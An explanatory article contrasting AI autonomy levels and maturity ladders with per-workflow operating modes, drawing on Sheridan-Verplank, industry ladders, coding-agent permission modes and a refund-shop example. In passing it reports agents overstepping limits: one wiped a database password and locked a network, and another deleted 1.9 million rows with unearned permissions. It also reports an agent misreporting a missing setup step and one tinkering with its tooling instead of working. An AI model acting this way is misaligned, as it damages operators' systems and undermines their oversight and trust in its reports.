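# AI autonomy as a ladder of maturity levels or a set of operating modes

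## What autonomy levels, maturity stages and operating modes are

An AI system's autonomy is the extent to which its designers have built it to operate without human involvement. Companies, standards bodies and regulators describe autonomy in two main ways. One is a series of numbered levels, which systems and the organisations using them climb as they mature. The other is a set of operating modes, from which an organisation picks one for each piece of work and switches to another when conditions change.

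An AI agent is software that runs on one or more AI models and takes actions in a computer environment. Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests. The shop can have the agent draft each refund for a clerk to issue, issue the refund after a clerk approves it, or issue the refund alone. These options can be seen as stages of progress, in which case a shop whose agent still only drafts refunds after two years has fallen behind. They can also be seen as settings, and the same shop might use all three in one afternoon without changing the software. The agent would issue small refunds alone, get approval for large ones, and only draft a refund when a clerk suspects fraud.

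### Autonomy, capability and permission

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy in much the same words and call it a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. They illustrate this with a fixed agent (the same model, tools and computer) and a single request, to explain the economic effect of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They sketch five designs for handling the request, named after the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. When the user is an operator, they plan the research and the agent offers search queries and summaries. When the user is a consultant, the agent draws up the plan, does the work and comes back for feedback. These designs are sketches, not experiments, but they are enough to show that the same agent can work with very different amounts of autonomy.

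Capability is what a system is technically able to do, regardless of what it is allowed to do. Some researchers do not separate it from autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which sounds much like an ability. The everyday meaning of "autonomy" makes the two easy to confuse. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, find two senses in the word: self-sufficiency, which a robot vacuum cleaner has when it cleans a room without help, and self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. A refund agent that does all the work but waits for a clerk's approval is self-sufficient but barely self-directed.

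Permission is what an organisation authorises a system to do without asking, in a given deployment. A vendor may build an agent to issue refunds unattended, and a shop may still require a clerk's approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, ExxonMobil, 2026) scores the two separately, with capability levels from C1 to C5 and allowed levels from A1 to A5. Capability only sets a ceiling, so an agent rated C3, which can plan and call tools, may be allowed up to A3. The company chooses a level under that ceiling based on the potential impact, whether it can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable for mistakes.

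### Levels, stages and modes

An autonomy level is a numbered category in a scheme that sorts systems by how much they do without a human. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) gives a typical set. At L0 the agent only observes, for example by retrieving and summarising records. At L1 it drafts and a human executes. At L2 it prepares a structured action and a human approves the submission. At L3 it executes reversible or low-risk actions by itself, within a policy and a budget. L4 covers high-impact workflows, but only where the company has explicitly accepted the risk. The shop's arrangements correspond to L1, L2 and L3, the last at least for small refunds.

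A maturity stage is one step on a maturity ladder, an ordered series in which each higher step counts as progress and builds on the one below. These ladders usually rate an organisation rather than a piece of software. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviews several for AI agents, including Microsoft's, which runs from experimentation to agent-first operation across strategy, governance, technology and culture. According to *The CASE Framework*, these models measure whether governance activities exist and how broadly companies have adopted them. A shop with thorough logs, good tests and well-trained clerks could therefore rate highly for governance while its refund agent only writes drafts. Some ladders, however, treat growing autonomy as the sign of growing maturity, such as the consulting frameworks that lead from copilots up to orchestrated fleets of agents.

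An operating mode defines how a human and a machine divide acting, approving, monitoring and fallback under stated conditions. Fallback means what happens, and who acts, when the automation fails or leaves the conditions its designers had in mind. For example, the shop might have a mode for refunds above $200 in which the agent prepares the payment, a clerk approves it, and a supervisor checks a daily sample. If no clerk answers within a day, the request goes to the phone team. A level number usually covers only who acts and who approves, so it would leave out the supervisor and the phone team.

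### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Writers usually trace numbered autonomy levels to a report on underwater robots, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). It reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching their depth limits and risked their lives if they went deeper. Remote-controlled vehicles spared them that risk, but the vehicles' arms were slower and less dexterous than hands, their cameras showed little in murky water, and signals arrived late. A fully autonomous robot would have been attractive, but nobody knew how to build one.

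According to Johnson and colleagues, the two engineers proposed levels of automation as a way to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without complete autonomy. The engineers paired the levels with supervisory control, in which a person hands tasks to a machine and then monitors it. In one system then under development at the same MIT laboratory, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it into a box, have the computer repeat them at the press of a button, and take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

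In the condensed form that later authors reproduce, the scale looks like this:

| Level | What the computer does | What changes from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | (bottom of the scale) |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The computer finds the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The computer discards some |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The computer makes a single recommendation |
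| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | The computer executes |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time | Silence counts as consent |
| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the human | The human can no longer stop it beforehand |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | The human has to ask |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it decides to | The computer controls the reporting |
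| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | The human drops out |

Different steps change different things. Up to level 4, the computer takes over more of the thinking by finding options, discarding some and recommending one. At level 5 it starts to act, and levels 6 and 7 reduce the human's control over the action. From there to level 9, only the reporting changes. A refund agent may issue the same payment in the same way at level 5 and level 9, but as the level rises, the clerk first has less power to stop the payment and then becomes less likely to hear about it.

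Miller (2005) concludes in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* that the levels describe the authority relationship between human and machine, with little information about which tasks the machine performs. An agent that refunds a five-dollar delivery fee and an agent that closes customers' accounts can both be at level 7. Authority can also differ from task to task within one job. In Miller's example of a reconnaissance flight, no single level describes the whole flight well, because a supervisor could require approval for getting the aircraft airborne, grant full authority for flying to the target, and accept only recommendations for taking the photographs.

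The original table ran to three pages, with separate columns for the human's functions and the computer's, arrows between them, and a footnote indicating other possible variations. Its title restricted the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", so level 10 meant full autonomy over one decision, not over a whole job. The bottom of the scale has also changed since then. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the lowest levels originally described a human who does everything up to the point where the computer carries out the decision, so the computer still provided some assistance.

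In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan later recalled that he and Verplank wanted to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not. Critics complained that their scale gave designers no guidance, and he replies that the original paper was never meant to give any. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote him as saying that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) also treats them as a vocabulary for describing the state of interaction at a given moment. By Sheridan's account, then, the scale that today's ladders descend from was meant for discussing automation. The ladders may still be useful for purposes its inventors didn't have in mind.

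### Nominal and ordinal scales

What a scale can be used for depends partly on what kind of scale it is. A nominal scale only sorts cases into categories. For example, the blood groups A, B, AB and O are different, but none is higher than another. A hospital could number them 1 to 4 in any order without losing any information. With a nominal scale, one can do little more than check whether two cases fall in the same category and count how many fall in each.

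An ordinal scale sorts things and ranks them. Finishing places in a race are the usual example. If the winner beat the runner-up and the runner-up beat the third runner, then the winner also beat the third runner. The places do not measure the gaps between runners, so one gap may be a second and the next a minute. Any numbers that keep the order would work equally well, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 5, 90.

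A company that reports a mean autonomy level of 3.4 assumes that the steps between levels are equal, but an ordinal scale only ranks the levels. Suppose one department runs two agents at level 3, and another runs one at level 1 and one at level 5. Both average 3. Relabeling level 5 as level 9 keeps the levels in the same order but raises the second department's average to 5, while the first's stays at 3. The agents haven't changed, so the average depends on how the levels are numbered.

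Numbered categories are ordinal only if some relation, such as "operates with less human involvement than", puts them in one consistent order.

### Three claims inside the word "level"

Calling something a level can imply as many as three claims: that systems can be sorted into these categories, that the categories can be ranked, and that a higher category is better or comes later.

Sorting agents into levels is the least controversial use of these schemes, although they divide the levels differently. Drafting a refund is level 4 for Sheridan and Verplank, L1 in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* and A2 for Zheng and colleagues. The different numbers are harmless, but the boundaries matter more. Sheridan and Verplank put issuing a refund with approval and issuing it alone on different levels. For Zheng and colleagues, both can fall under A3, as long as the shop can reverse the payment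 or limit the damage. An agent that is given more freedom can therefore move up in one scheme and stay at the same level in another. Each scheme can still be internally consistent, which may be all a shop needs to write rules for its agents.

Johnson and colleagues deny that the ten levels are ordinal, though ranking them seems safe enough when the task and everything else are held fixed, since an agent that needs approval does less by itself than one that doesn't. They argue that a computer that offers options isn't necessarily less autonomous than one that chooses, because it may filter the options and the human may have no other way to learn what they are. For example, a level 3 agent that shows the clerk "refund" and "store credit" but leaves out "replacement" has already decided much of the case. It is also unclear how to rank an agent that refunds up to $20 alone against one that refunds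 any amount with approval. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that ranking levels on a single scale assumes more automation must mean less human control, when a design could aim for a lot of both.

Ranking levels from low to high does not imply that moving up is progress. A stove's burner settings are ranked, but high is not more mature than low. An article from Technology and Society on the driving automation levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body, argues that a scheme with a built-in direction makes a poor roadmap if it doesn't address whether reaching the end is desirable. Some schemes for AI agents rank levels without recommending the highest. Feng and colleagues call their levels escalating, yet they consider the lowest well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3,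 and they let a company lower an agent's level as readily as raise it.

Saying that one way of operating comes later is also different from saying that it is better. Every shop might adopt unattended refunds last and still serve its customers worse with them. Unattended refunds might also work best for customers in a shop that never had an approval stage.

Someone who defends a maturity ladder therefore has to defend sorting, ranking and progress together, while someone who defends operating modes needs only the sorting. They can even accept the ranking, as with the stove, and still deny that moving a workflow up it is progress. The two sides disagree about whether one order holds across different kinds of work, whether moving up it tends to improve results, and whether successful organisations have in fact passed through the stages in sequence. If the shop puts its clerks back in charge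 of approvals every December, when fraud rises, a defender of the ladder has to count that as a step down. A defender of modes can treat it as an ordinary change of setting and judge it by that month's losses and queues.

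## How maturity ladders work and the case for them

Besides a list of stages, the shop needs to know what its refund agent has to show before it moves up, which safeguards must exist by then, and what would send the agent back down. The ladders that companies and engineers published in 2026 describe moving up in much more detail than moving back down.

### The parts of a ladder

One of the more complete ladders comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance for cloud computing and AI. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, by its chief executive (Reavis, 2026), proposes six levels, with stricter controls and more senior sign-off as autonomy rises.

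| Level | What the AI does | Main controls | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Informs people and takes no action | Checks on output quality and data leaks | (not specified) |
| 1 | Acts once a human approves each action | An approval gate in front of every action | Business owner |
| 2 | Carries out a plan or batch that a human approved | Progress monitoring, pause, rollback | Manager and security team |
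| 3 | Acts alone within set boundaries and escalates the rest | Software that blocks violations, full logs | Review board |
| 4 | Acts alone across a broad scope while humans watch for anomalies | Continuous monitoring, a kill switch | Executives, who formally accept the risk |
| 5 | Sets its own goals | No adequate controls exist yet | Unsuitable for business use |

The levels are ordered by how far human approval is from the individual action. At level 1, a clerk approves each refund. At level 2, the clerk approves a morning's batch of refunds, and at level 3 the shop approves only a limit, such as $50 per refund. Reviews also become more frequent, from once a year at level 1 to perhaps once a week at level 4. Reavis insists that software has to enforce the limits. A policy that allows an agent to change only test systems gives little protection if the agent has the password to the live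 ones.

A gate is a condition for moving up. Some ladders have numerical gates. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), for example, runs from fixed automation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most tasks. To reach the second level, a system must score at least 0.5 for autonomy on bounded tasks, handle at least three tools, and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly. To reach the third, it must keep improving itself for at least seven consecutive days. Anyone with the data can check such gates. The bottom level requires a higher autonomy score, 0.95, but on scripted work. A system can therefore move up while its autonomy score falls, because the tasks get harder.

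Safeguards usually accumulate from one level to the next. In the eight-level scheme for software teams that Bassim Eledath proposed in March 2026, levels 3 to 5 are prerequisites for levels 6 to 8. According to *The 8 Levels of Agentic Engineering*, a team that automates on top of vague prompts and badly described tools only makes the problems they cause worse.

Reavis suggests a demotion rule, under which an agent might normally run at level 3 but drop to level 1 automatically when monitoring detects an anomaly, during a security incident, or in an unusually sensitive setting. He lists this among his open questions, and he isn't sure the whole scheme is worth developing.

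### "Levels of AGI"

Some ladders tie autonomy to what the AI can do. In an influential early one, "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, in *Position*), a Google DeepMind team rates a system's performance against adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. The team rates narrow and general systems separately. In September 2023 it placed ChatGPT at Emerging AGI, one step below Competent, although ChatGPT already wrote short essays at a Competent level.

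A second scale has six levels of autonomy, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Rising capability "unlocks" the higher levels. For example, Emerging AGI is probably good enough for a consultant that summarises documents on request. A fully autonomous personal assistant probably needs Exceptional AGI or better, and Morris and colleagues listed it as not yet unlocked.

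In Morris and colleagues' scheme, as in Zheng and colleagues', capability sets only the maximum autonomy a system can have. Morris and colleagues point out that even when fully self-driving cars are common, people may want a manual car for driving lessons, licence tests, fun, or weather that blinds the sensors. They also expect that developers might deploy one system with different amounts of autonomy in different circumstances. Their capability scale is a ladder, but their autonomy scale works more like a set of options that expands as capability grows.

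The capability scale is also hard to use for deciding when to give a system more autonomy. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks count and what share of them a system has to pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with clarifying the role of autonomy, but objects that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks. Systems can also do worse in use than in tests. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but say it may be only Competent in practice because most people struggle to write good prompts for it. A shop therefore can't give its refund agent more autonomy just because the model behind it has moved up a level.

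### The coding ladders of 2026

By early 2026 some programmers were letting AI agents write code for hours unattended, and they had their own ladders for it. The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro based his on the levels of driving automation. The software developer Simon Willison summarises it in *The Five Levels* (2026). Level 0 is "spicy autocomplete". At level 1 the AI is an intern that writes unimportant snippets. At level 2 it is a junior developer, and a human still checks every line. At level 3 it writes most of the code and the human becomes a full-time reviewer. At level 4 the human manages agents through specifications and plans. Level 5 is the "dark factory", which turns specifications into software without anyone reading the code.

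Shapiro presents this as a description of what he has seen. In a passage quoted in another post titled *The Five Levels*, he reports watching dozens of companies move through the same tiers. That would be evidence for a real sequence, but it is one observer's impression of the companies he happened to meet. Willison adds a first-hand account of the top level, from a small team at the company StrongDM. Nobody on the team reads the AI's code. They have replaced code review with other checks, which the humans design, and much of the agents' work goes into tests, demonstrations and simulations of connected systems. Willison found the results convincing, and some of the team had spent over 20 years on software that had to be highly reliable.

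James Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, argues that a programmer's level depends on how easily and reliably tests can catch an agent's mistakes. On his own well-tested code he works at Shapiro's level 4, giving agents specifications before bed and reviewing the results in the morning. In the same week, with the same model, he drops back to level 2 on a client's old code, where the tests are unreliable. This is one programmer's experience, but it makes it hard to assign a single level to a person, let alone a company.

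In January 2026, Steve Yegge's *Welcome to Gas Town* set out eight stages to introduce Gas Town, his tool for running 20 to 30 coding agents at once. At stage 2, an agent in the code editor asks permission before it runs tools, and at stage 3 the programmer turns the permission requests off. By stage 5, the agent works outside the editor, and the programmer might not look at its changes. The later stages mostly add agents. The programmer runs three to five at stage 6 and ten or more at stage 7, then builds software to manage them at stage 8.

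Yegge warns that anyone below stage 7, or perhaps a very brave stage 6, isn't ready for Gas Town. That requirement concerns the programmer's experience. He sets no requirement for the step where the permission requests disappear, and says only that trust goes up. He knew the danger. In July 2025, in a passage that Willison reposted, he described giving an agent access to his live systems, where it promptly wiped a database password and locked his network. He called running agents without permission checks "dangerous and stupid" for anyone unwilling to take that kind of risk.

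The engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, objects that Yegge's ladder uses one scale for both how far a programmer lets one agent go and how well the programmer coordinates many. A single number can't show the difference between closely supervising ten agents and letting one agent run all night. Osmani still uses a six-level ladder of his own, but he expects a good day's work to involve several levels.

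### Ladders for whole organisations

Unlike the coding ladders, which rate a way of working, Microsoft's ladder for AI agents rates a company. According to its overview, *Agentic AI adoption maturity model*, the ladder is partly meant to address what a company needs before it gives agents more autonomy.

Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* advises companies to expect uneven results across the areas it assesses and not to combine them into a single score, which could hide a serious gap. A company may be strong in security but only beginning to redesign its work, and one department may be further along than another. The model is therefore several ladders side by side, and a company's position is its level on each. This helps a company find missing safeguards, but it doesn't produce the single score a board might want.

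The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which created the Capability Maturity Model for software development, released an AI Adoption Maturity Model with the consultancy Accenture in June 2026. The university's announcement, *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*, cites as motivation that 95% of companies report little or no return from AI and only 8% have scaled it across the business. Those figures explain why companies want guidance, but they are not evidence that companies do better by climbing a ladder.

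### The case for climbing in order

The best argument for taking the stages in order is that the early ones produce evidence that the later ones don't. While a clerk approves every refund, the shop can compare each of the agent's proposals with the clerk's decision, and a wrong proposal takes up only a minute of the clerk's time. Once the agent issues refunds alone, the shop no longer has that comparison, and the agent's mistakes cost money. A shop that starts with unattended refunds has to learn about those mistakes from complaints and from its accounts.

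Individual users seem to extend trust in a similar way. Osmani recalls a study by Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, that compared users who had about 750 sessions with users who had fewer than 50. The experienced users let more actions through automatically and also interrupted the agent more often. However, people who trust AI may just be more likely to keep using it.

Another argument is that a gate makes companies invest in safeguards before they delegate. Monitoring and rollback are easy to postpone while they are optional. Dash0's *The Six Levels of Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), from a vendor of monitoring software, explains how each step depends on the one before, using pull requests (proposed changes to a program). A team needs automated review before humans can stop reading the code. That review has to run for a while before the team knows which services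 can accept changes without approval. The team then has to see which failures recur and write down how to fix them before agents can handle most of the work alone. Dash0 concludes that no level can be skipped and cites an agent that deleted 1.9 million rows from a live database, using permissions it had not earned.

This is a good argument for building safeguards in a certain order, but a weaker one for granting autonomy in a certain order. The refund shop could build its logs, spending cap and reversal tool first, test the agent on last year's requests, and then go straight to unattended refunds under $10. Dash0 also claims that more than a dozen authors arrived at the same levels independently. But by its own account they all use the driving levels as their reference, which may be why they agree.

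Raising the controls step by step also keeps costs in proportion, since the shop doesn't have to pay for round-the-clock monitoring of an agent that only writes drafts. Under Reavis's sign-off rules, anyone who wants more autonomy for an agent must persuade more senior people, who can ask what has changed since the last request.

Reavis emphasises the shared vocabulary that levels provide. Insurers, regulators and car buyers can learn that a Level 2 car needs an attentive driver, and he wants boards and insurers to have a similar vocabulary for AI agents. From conversations and industry surveys, he estimates that most organisations using agents have no formal classification of their autonomy. Dash0 adds that levels make boasts easier to check, because a team whose members approve every pull request is at its level 2 no matter how much code the AI writes.

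Maturity ladders don't yet share a vocabulary. At Reavis's level 3, the AI acts alone within limits, while at Dash0's level 3, a human still approves every change before it goes in. The mismatch does no harm within one company, but an insurer told that a customer's agents are at level 3 has to find out which ladder the customer is using.

### What a clean record proves

Ladders that promote on evidence need to know how much evidence is enough. Suppose every refund has the same probability p of going wrong, independently of the others. The probability of n clean refunds in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record of this length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

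(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. For a shop that handles 50 refunds a day, the numbers look like this:

| Clean refunds in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Less than half a day |
| 100 | 3% | 2 days |
| 300 | 1% | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 days |

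To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 refunds with no failures. If one goes wrong, it needs about 4,700 in total. A two-month wait may be acceptable for refunds, but if the agent also closes customer accounts, and the shop closes five a week, 3,000 closures with no failures would take more than 11 years. Promotion by track record therefore suits frequent tasks where mistakes do little harm. For rare and serious tasks, the shop has to rely on simulated cases and hard limits, or keep a human in charge.

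The promotion rule that Dash0 reports looks weak by this standard. Among other conditions, a service may accept changes without approval once humans have overridden fewer than 10% of its last 20 pull requests, meaning at most one. A service with a true override rate of 20% would pass this test in about 7% of 20-request samples, and one with a rate of 5% would fail it in about 26%. If the team checks again after every pull request, the service with the 20% rate gets many chances to pass. A sample of 20 can expose a very unreliable agent but gives almost no information about a failure that occurs once in 500 changes.

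Even a long record is evidence only about the kind of work in it. Suppose 2,970 of the shop's 3,000 clean refunds were small delivery fees and 30 were disputed purchases. For the disputed purchases alone, the upper bound on the failure rate is almost 10%. If disputes grow from 1% of requests to 20% in December, the record no longer rules out an overall failure rate of nearly 2%, 20 times the limit the shop thought it had established. The evidence is also weaker if failures come in clusters. If refunds succeed or fail in batches of 100 because each batch relies on the same price list, 3,000 clean refunds amount to only 30 independent trials.

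A new model can invalidate the whole record. Gas Town launched with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to Yegge, whom Willison (2026) quotes, it worked brilliantly up to version 4.6 but broke down with version 4.7, which kept adjusting Gas Town instead of doing real work. Yegge mentions other problems, but he calls the new version the last straw. Strictly speaking, the shop would have to start counting from zero after every such update, and at 50 refunds a day it might not finish before the next one. It can speed this up by running the new model on stored requests, although these can't test how the model handles customers who reply or change their story.

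### The top rung as a target

The usual objection to ladders is that people treat the top as the goal. Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's "levels" of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, by a former adviser to Google's car project, gives one insider's interpretation of how this happened with self-driving cars. When the US road-safety regulator published its levels, none of the higher stages existed and even Google didn't know what it wanted to build, yet the levels influenced products and ideas about regulation. The article also criticises Tesla for presenting its driver-assistance system as a stepping stone while selling a "full self driving" package that did not yet exist. But companies don't have to follow the levels in order. The adviser recalls helping to push Google away from a highway car with an occasional human driver and towards a city taxi in a limited area.

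Coding ladders create similar pressure. O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code* reports an interview in which Yegge compares programmers who still read their code to Formula One drivers who have parked to look at the engine while everyone races past. Osmani has seen people treat autonomy as a status symbol and run agents more freely than their checks can support. He recommends praising those who choose the right level.

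Defenders of ladders reply that gates and demotion rules prevent this, and some also set firm limits. Reavis rules out level 5 for businesses today. Dash0 accepts that services handling logins, billing or customer data may never qualify to run without approval.

The gates are less reliable when the people who want the promotion also produce the evidence for it. A low override rate may mean the agent is good, or it may mean the clerks have stopped reading what they approve. Osmani describes this approval fatigue as the typical failure of supervised work. The shop can guard against it by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue and counting how many the clerks catch.

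Demotion rules have a different weakness, because promotion removes the clerk who used to notice the failures. Suppose the agent issues all 50 daily refunds alone and a supervisor checks a random 5% of them. If the failure rate rises to 1%, the agent gets one refund wrong every two days on average. The supervisor finds the first bad one after about 40 days on average, by which time the agent has made about 20 mistakes. Customers will report some of these sooner, but mostly the ones where they received too little.

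Demotion also requires someone to take the work back. If a clerk needs three minutes per refund, having clerks approve refunds again takes two and a half hours of their time every day. A shop that has reassigned its clerks can't free up that time at short notice. To keep the demotion rule usable, it would have to hold the time in reserve and keep the clerks in practice, and so would lose part of the savings from promotion.

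## How operating modes are chosen for each workflow

With operating modes, the shop decides in advance when clerks take over approvals and when they hand them back. Three modes for the refund agent might look like this:

| | Small refund | Large refund | Suspected fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Agent | Agent | Clerk, using the agent's draft |
| Who approves | Nobody | Clerk | Supervisor |
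| Who monitors | Supervisor, checking a random 5% | Supervisor, checking a daily sample | Fraud team |
| Fallback | Clerks | Phone team, if no clerk answers within a day | Phone team |
| What starts it | A request up to the shop's limit | A request above the limit | A fraud warning on the account |
| What ends it | Payment, or too many errors in the sample | Payment or refusal | The fraud team clears the account |

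Here the request selects the mode, so the shop doesn't have to decide what level its agent has reached. Events can also trigger a switch, but the conditions for switching are harder to write. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had located it. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had already seen the code for that step. After the first mistake, a supervisor could have taken over, checked the agent's later statements more closely, or let it carry on.

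The supervisor also needs to know when to hand control back to the AI. If the shop starts requiring approval for small refunds after a bad week and doesn't set a condition for ending the requirement, the clerks may still be approving them a year later.

### Koopman's five vehicle modes

The car industry has had this problem for longer. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, Koopman (2021) proposed five modes for telling drivers what they are responsible for. He leaves the SAE driving levels to engineers, partly because people use them loosely. Carmakers mean different things by "Level 3", and people talk about a "Level 2+" that the standard doesn't define.

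| Mode | Who drives | Who keeps the driving safe | Who handles other safety | Who answers for a driving error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Human | Human | Human | The driver, as in any car |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Human | Human | The driver, unless no reasonable driver could have intervened |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Human | Not the driver |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | There is no driver to blame |
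| Road testing | Vehicle | Trained safety driver | Human | The testing organisation |

"Other safety" includes buckling up children, securing cargo and dealing with the aftermath of a crash. The SAE levels leave these jobs out, but a company needs someone to handle them before it can send out a car with no driver.

The Supervised and Road testing rows divide the work the same way, but road testing uses a test driver with special training and procedures for catching the faults of an immature system. Koopman thinks ordinary drivers can supervise a car that keeps its lane and distance on a highway, but not one that also turns at intersections. A more capable car may therefore need a more qualified supervisor, so the choice of mode depends on the people available as well as the machine.

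One car can use several modes on one trip. In Koopman's example, it is Autonomous in a specially equipped parking garage, Automated on limited-access highways, Supervised on certain main roads and Assistive everywhere else. Each mode has its own operational design domain, the engineering term for the conditions an automated function can handle. Koopman insists that the car be in exactly one mode at any moment and that the driver know which. His first four modes have an order, because the human hands over the driving, then the safety of the driving, then everything else. But switching from Autonomous to Assistive when the car leaves the garage for a country road is not a drop in maturity.

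### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents now come with modes built in. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What Anthropic recommends it for |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands | Code the user is reviewing anyway |
| Plan | Reads, and may run commands that a second model has approved | Exploring code before changing it |
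| Auto | Everything, with a second model checking in the background | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance | Locked-down scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated machines only |

These modes would be hard to rank by autonomy. In "don't ask" mode, the agent never interrupts anyone, but any action that would normally need approval fails, so the agent can do less than it could in Manual mode with a cooperative user.

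According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user can switch modes at any time with a keyboard shortcut. Plan mode ends when the user approves the plan, and the user then chooses whether to approve the edits one by one or let auto mode take over. In auto mode, the second model blocks actions such as deploying to live systems or deleting cloud storage in bulk. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

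This fallback needs a user at the keyboard, and there usually isn't one when Claude Code runs as part of a script. In that case, the agent keeps working after repeated blocks, although the forbidden action still doesn't run. A company that uses the same mode for interactive and scripted work therefore has a human fallback only for the interactive work.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has one setting that limits what it can reach and another that determines when it must ask for approval, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. A user can confine Codex to reading, let it edit files within one folder, or remove the limits. Separately, the user can have it ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to exceed those limits, or never ask. With the option described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent can review the requests in the user's place, while the limits on the first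 agent stay the same.

The refund shop could make the same three choices separately. It could limit the agent to refunds on recent orders, have it ask before refunding more than a certain amount, and send those questions to a clerk or another model.

### User roles and operational reach

Feng and colleagues number their five user roles as levels, but the roles also differ in what the user can do when something goes wrong. A collaborator can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. A consultant may only be able to pause the agent and send it instructions. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read a log and use an emergency off switch.

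Feng and colleagues recommend the collaborator role when the agent does some parts of a job unreliably, or when people want to keep practising a skill. The approver role suits work with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm, as long as the approver keeps reading what they approve. Feng and colleagues consider the observer role too risky in most cases, but make exceptions for agents in a sealed test environment and for work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

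They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day unsupervised. An agent with dozens of tools has a lot of agency, but it has little autonomy if it checks every step with its user.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, measure agency by operational reach, meaning what an agent can see and change. At their lowest level, the agent only works with text it is given. At the second, it can use safe local tools, such as a form checker. At the third, it can read outside sources. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, and at the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and official filings.

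In Safin and Balta's scheme, whether an action is reversible depends on the action itself, not on who approves it. A clerk's signature doesn't make a refund easier to recover, but a one-day hold does, because the shop can still cancel the refund before the money leaves. They call this kind of hold write staging, and it reduces the agent's reach without adding human approval.

Reach and autonomy limit each other. More autonomy leaves humans fewer chances to correct a mistake, so Safin and Balta argue that a more autonomous agent should have only as much reach as it can handle reliably. An agent that scans new laws and posts summaries to an internal page can run almost unattended, since it can't alter any official record. An agent that sends formal notices can still be useful if an official triggers each one.

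Safin and Balta describe a public-sector office that uses an agent to sort incoming mail and forward it to the right department. At first an expert approved every item before the agent sent it. As the agent's accuracy improved, the office removed that step, and now only items with a low confidence score go to an expert. A defender of ladders can fairly call this a promotion based on evidence, but the office also runs two modes side by side. It could remove the approval step partly because recipients can spot a misdirected letter. Safin and Balta don't give the accuracy figures or the confidence threshold, so it is hard to tell how cautious the decision was.

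### ExxonMobil's two deployments

ExxonMobil's framework rates capability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5. Zheng and colleagues apply it to two deployed systems and place both one permission level below the maximum that their capability would allow.

One system at ExxonMobil finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes each request to specialised agents, which locate the gap, look for the cause in the logs and start a job to fill in the missing data. Because the system can plan and carry out all this from a request to "find and fix data gaps", it rates C4 and could run at A4, where nobody supervises individual steps. ExxonMobil runs it at A3, where a human monitors the results and approves consequential actions.

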